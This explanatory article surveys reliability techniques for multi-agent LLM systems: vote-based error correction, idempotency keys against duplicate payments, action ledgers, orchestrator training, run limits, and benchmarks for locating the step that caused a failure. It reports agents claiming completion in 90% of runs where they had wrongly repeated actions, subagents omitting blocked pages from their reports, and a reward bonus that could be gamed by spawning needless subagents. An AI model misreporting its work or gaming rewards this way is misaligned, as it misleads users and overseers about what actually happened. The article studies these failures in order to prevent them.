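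The formula also assumes that errors are independent. To make them more so, MAKER discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to change the average much, but discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been only one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. There were far more when a program repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. Even with the discards, one move took 18 rounds.

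The result depends heavily on the strategy in the prompt. The model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle or divide it into steps. The strategy also gave each call one right answer, so the scaffold could count identical replies. That method would not work for a research report, because two good paragraphs would never match word for word.

Voting also can't fix a bad plan. If the strategy had been wrong, the calls would have carried it out and agreed with each other. When people can describe a task this precisely, they can often write a program for it, and a few lines of Python solve the Tower of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than invent one. They have also let agents divide a task themselves and vote on the division, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

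When answers can't be compared directly, a second model call can check the first. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to decide whether the work is good will approve whatever it receives. It needs explicit criteria, such as a list of the customer's questions that a reply must answer.

### A payment whose confirmation is lost

Voting is safe when a discarded answer has no effect on anything else. Payments need a different remedy.

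Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $200 for an invoice, and receives a timeout error instead of a confirmation. There are three possibilities:

- The request never arrived.
- The service charged the card, but the confirmation got lost.
- The request is delayed and will go through in a few minutes.

The error message is the same in each case. If the agent sends the request again, the customer pays twice in the second and third cases. If it gives up, the customer never pays in the first.

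If the agent checks the customer's recent charges before it retries, it avoids a double payment when only the confirmation was lost. But if the first request is delayed, the charge isn't listed yet, so the agent sends a second request and both go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. The agent must eventually resend the request in case the first one never arrived, and a delayed first request could still arrive after that.

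The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label such as "invoice-1042" that the agent attaches to the request. The service carries out only one request with each key and returns the original result for any repeat. The agent can then safely resend the request in all three cases if it uses the same key. A new key such as "invoice-1042-retry1" would allow a second charge.

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other work. Most actions in the standard version didn't accept keys, although charges did. The tasks included an instruction to do everything exactly once. The six strongest models still repeated actions in many runs:

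| What went wrong | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was delayed | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The first figure is low because these models nearly always checked before retrying. In another test with four models, Li let agents attach a key to any action that could cause a duplicate. The agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with repeated actions fell from 28% to 4%.

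Waiting before the check is a good alternative only if delays are short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes made 99% of runs correct. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour made 84% correct, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys that the scaffold attached automatically, 94% were correct and the average run took a minute and a half.

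Some safeguards reduced reliability. When Li added automatic retries of failed requests, a common feature of programming libraries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the scaffold repeated the action before the model could check. In another setup, the model was told that the scaffold would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help less often, and its rate of repeated actions after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

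Users often won't find out about the mistake from the agent. In 90% of the runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) report that checking before a retry cut the share of runs with repeated actions from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another, at the highest fault rate they tested. But they tested only one small Gemini model, and they told the comparison agent to retry without checking. The strongest models in Li's tests rarely retry without checking, so they have less to gain.

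### How much evidence shows that work is done?

A programmer can add a key to a payment to prevent a retry from paying twice, because payments are a known kind of action. But a subagent that repairs a program chooses its actions as it goes, and may write files, install packages, fill a database and send messages. If it crashes halfway and the orchestrator restarts it, it may repeat some of them.

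In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) studied 147 recorded failures on a platform where agents write and repair software. In one failure, a component worked correctly, but its message log still contained messages from earlier runs of the same delegated task. A test that expected one message found three, so the component could not have passed however good its code was.

Shaikh and colleagues propose that the scaffold record every completed action in a ledger, so that a restarted subagent could skip those actions. They haven't built this ledger, but the platform has a similar safeguard that works for its own recovery actions, which its programmers could list in advance. The paper is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show that the general solution works.

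A ledger or a check also needs a rule for what counts as done. In the payment example, the invoice number has to match as well as the amount and the customer, because a $200 charge to the right customer could be last month's. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues make the same point about database records, where a check that only tests whether a record exists will accept one that is half written.

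Evidence of progress can mislead too. Shaikh and colleagues studied a platform that used to stop a repair when it seemed stuck. For some repairs, the platform measured progress by the name of the failing check, which was the same whether the agent had fixed four faults or none, so it stopped all of these repairs in the third round. One component had improved from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, and needed only one more small correction. All six of the run's components had been complete at one point, but the run ended with three complete.

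Shaikh and colleagues conclude that a scaffold should act only on evidence that can change, relates to the work in question, and comes out the same under the same conditions. Agents that write their own tests can easily violate the last requirement, because a badly written test may pass once and then fail on identical code. The platform records the exact code, software environment and test behind each result. If two results for the same combination disagree, it sets them aside instead of rerunning the test until it passes.

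### Training models to delegate

A small amount of training can make a model much better at using a recursive scaffold. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 runs by Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks, then trained Qwen3-8B on the 1,072 runs that scored above zero and took more than one step. The training used 48 hours of H100 computing time, very little by the standards of the field.

On the four main tests, the trained model scored a median of 28% higher than the untrained model in the same scaffold (a relative gain, so a score of 25 would become 32). It was also more than three times as fast, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better decisions and fewer mistakes.

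The training tasks were unrelated to the tests, so the model probably learned how to use the scaffold. It is less clear how much it learned about dividing up a task. Small models often fail as RLMs because they write bad code, so a model that stopped making such errors would improve even if it delegated no better than before.

Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce particular passages in a long text. The training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two relevant passages each, but the model also improved on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight relevant passages. A likely reason is that an RLM can use much the same loop for short and long texts. A longer text needs more sub-calls, but each can receive a piece of about the same size.

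Moonshot AI has trained an orchestrator on a much larger scale. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 can start up to 100 subagents, and its reward in training was

$$r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term rewards performance on the task, the second rewards working in parallel and the third rewards finishing. A model that hardly ever delegates can't learn from the results of delegating, so a bonus for parallel work may be useful at first. If the bonus stayed, though, the model could earn it by starting subagents it didn't need. Moonshot AI gradually changed the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ during training, but it hasn't published the full method. Even with this training, Kimi K2.5 wasn't the best orchestrator in the SwarmBench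 tests by Gao and colleagues.

Two other projects train the orchestrator but not the subagents. *E³-Orch* (2026) has the orchestrator try several decisions from the same point in a task, then compares them by result, cost and whether the plan can be carried out. *AOrchestra* (2026) trains on examples of good delegation decisions. In a separate method, another model reads the orchestrator's past runs and revises its prompt to improve results and lower costs.

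This kind of training could reduce one of the losses described earlier, because an orchestrator that leaves out an essential field name will tend to get a lower reward. It does less to improve the reports that come back, because an unchanged subagent that omits blocked pages from its reports will probably keep doing so unless the orchestrator learns to request that information.

### Limits and saved work

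An agent can get stuck without causing an error. On the platform Shaikh and colleagues studied, one agent made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so a safeguard that counts errors would not have stopped it, and a person had to end the run. The platform now stops an agent after four identical calls, or after four turns that produce neither new information nor a change to the files.

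Groups of agents can also get stuck in loops. Anthropic describes one in which an agent writes down a finding, a second adds a follow-up, and the first responds to that. It recommends a time limit, a rule that ends the work after several rounds without new findings, or an agent that decides when the answer is good enough. It also recommends deciding in advance what happens when a run reaches its limit, such as passing the task to a person or returning the best attempt with a warning. Otherwise the user may pay for a long run and get nothing.

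Limits on individual calls can add up to a very weak limit on the whole run. Suppose that every call can make 50 sub-calls and the recursion depth is three. The total can then reach

$$50 + 50^2 + 50^3 = 127{,}550$$

sub-calls. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost about $128. A single limit of 50 for the whole run would keep the cost to five cents, but one difficult part could use up all 50 calls. The platform in *Agent Mesh* therefore has separate limits for the whole run, for each component and for each recurring failure, among others. When some kinds of repair reach their limit, a stronger model gets one more round before the platform gives up.

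Strict safeguards can also block good work. Shaikh and colleagues count 12 such incidents among the 147. In the most expensive one, the platform misdiagnosed a fault and restricted the agent to the wrong files. The agent worked on the repair for 107 turns but could not read the file that contained the fault, and the platform accepted none of its changes.

Saving results during a run can reduce how much work is lost if the run stops early. Suppose an RLM is labelling 1,000 books in ten batches and crashes after the eighth. If the scaffold has saved the first eight sets of labels, it only has to run the last two batches.

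However, the restarted model may not behave as it did before. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as recovering "position but not behaviour". The model might use the label "science fiction" in the first eight batches and "sci-fi" in the last two, and code that compares labels would then miss matching pairs. Saving a fixed list of genres along with the results would prevent this. In the payment example, the scaffold should save the idempotency key before it sends the request. If it sends the request first and crashes before saving the key, the restarted agent may create a new key and charge the customer again.

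Shaikh and colleagues didn't test these safeguards against a version of the platform without them. They observed improvements after several of the changes, but other parts of the platform were changing at the same time, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Finding the call that caused a failure

When a system keeps failing, its programmers need to know which call to fix, and this isn't always the call with the first mistake. In the earlier search for *The Calamity Club*, for example, the orchestrator asked about a film, the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the guess.

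Two benchmarks test whether a model can find the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. Who&When contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, according to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026). *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which contains 220 failed runs from three systems. TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If the orchestrator was supposed to check answers, the decisive step for *The Calamity Club* was when it accepted 1913, because it could still have corrected the mistake until then.

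The next table gives the average results on TraceElephant for a model that could search through the records:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent wrote, and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Full record and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, the correct answer and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full record only | 59.1% | 26.1% |

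*ReCast* (2026) gives an average of 25.1 possible steps per run for two of the three systems, so a random guess would find the right step about 4% of the time. The model found it in about a third of cases. Chen and colleagues cite step accuracies of 12.5% to 13.5% on Who&When, whose logs contain only what the agents wrote.

The largest improvement came from records that also included each agent's instructions and everything it had read. Without this information, a programmer can't tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. Rerunning suspicious steps added only three points. Even a full record lacks any reasoning that the model didn't write down.

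Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and a fixed set of agents. The model identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. This matters because a bad early plan can affect all the work that follows.

The models that did best in these tests were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better. But perfect accuracy may not be possible, because the experts who labelled the runs often disagreed at first and had to settle the uncertain cases together. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for several reasonable explanations of the same failure.

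A wrong diagnosis can also do damage if the system acts on it automatically. In one incident in *Agent Mesh*, two components had caused a failure, but the platform ordered repairs to five. The agents responsible for the other three then broke working code. The platform now traces how far a piece of work got and sends the repair to the component responsible for the first missing step. In the same situation, it orders repairs only to the two at fault. If the evidence is unclear, it is designed not to rule out any component.
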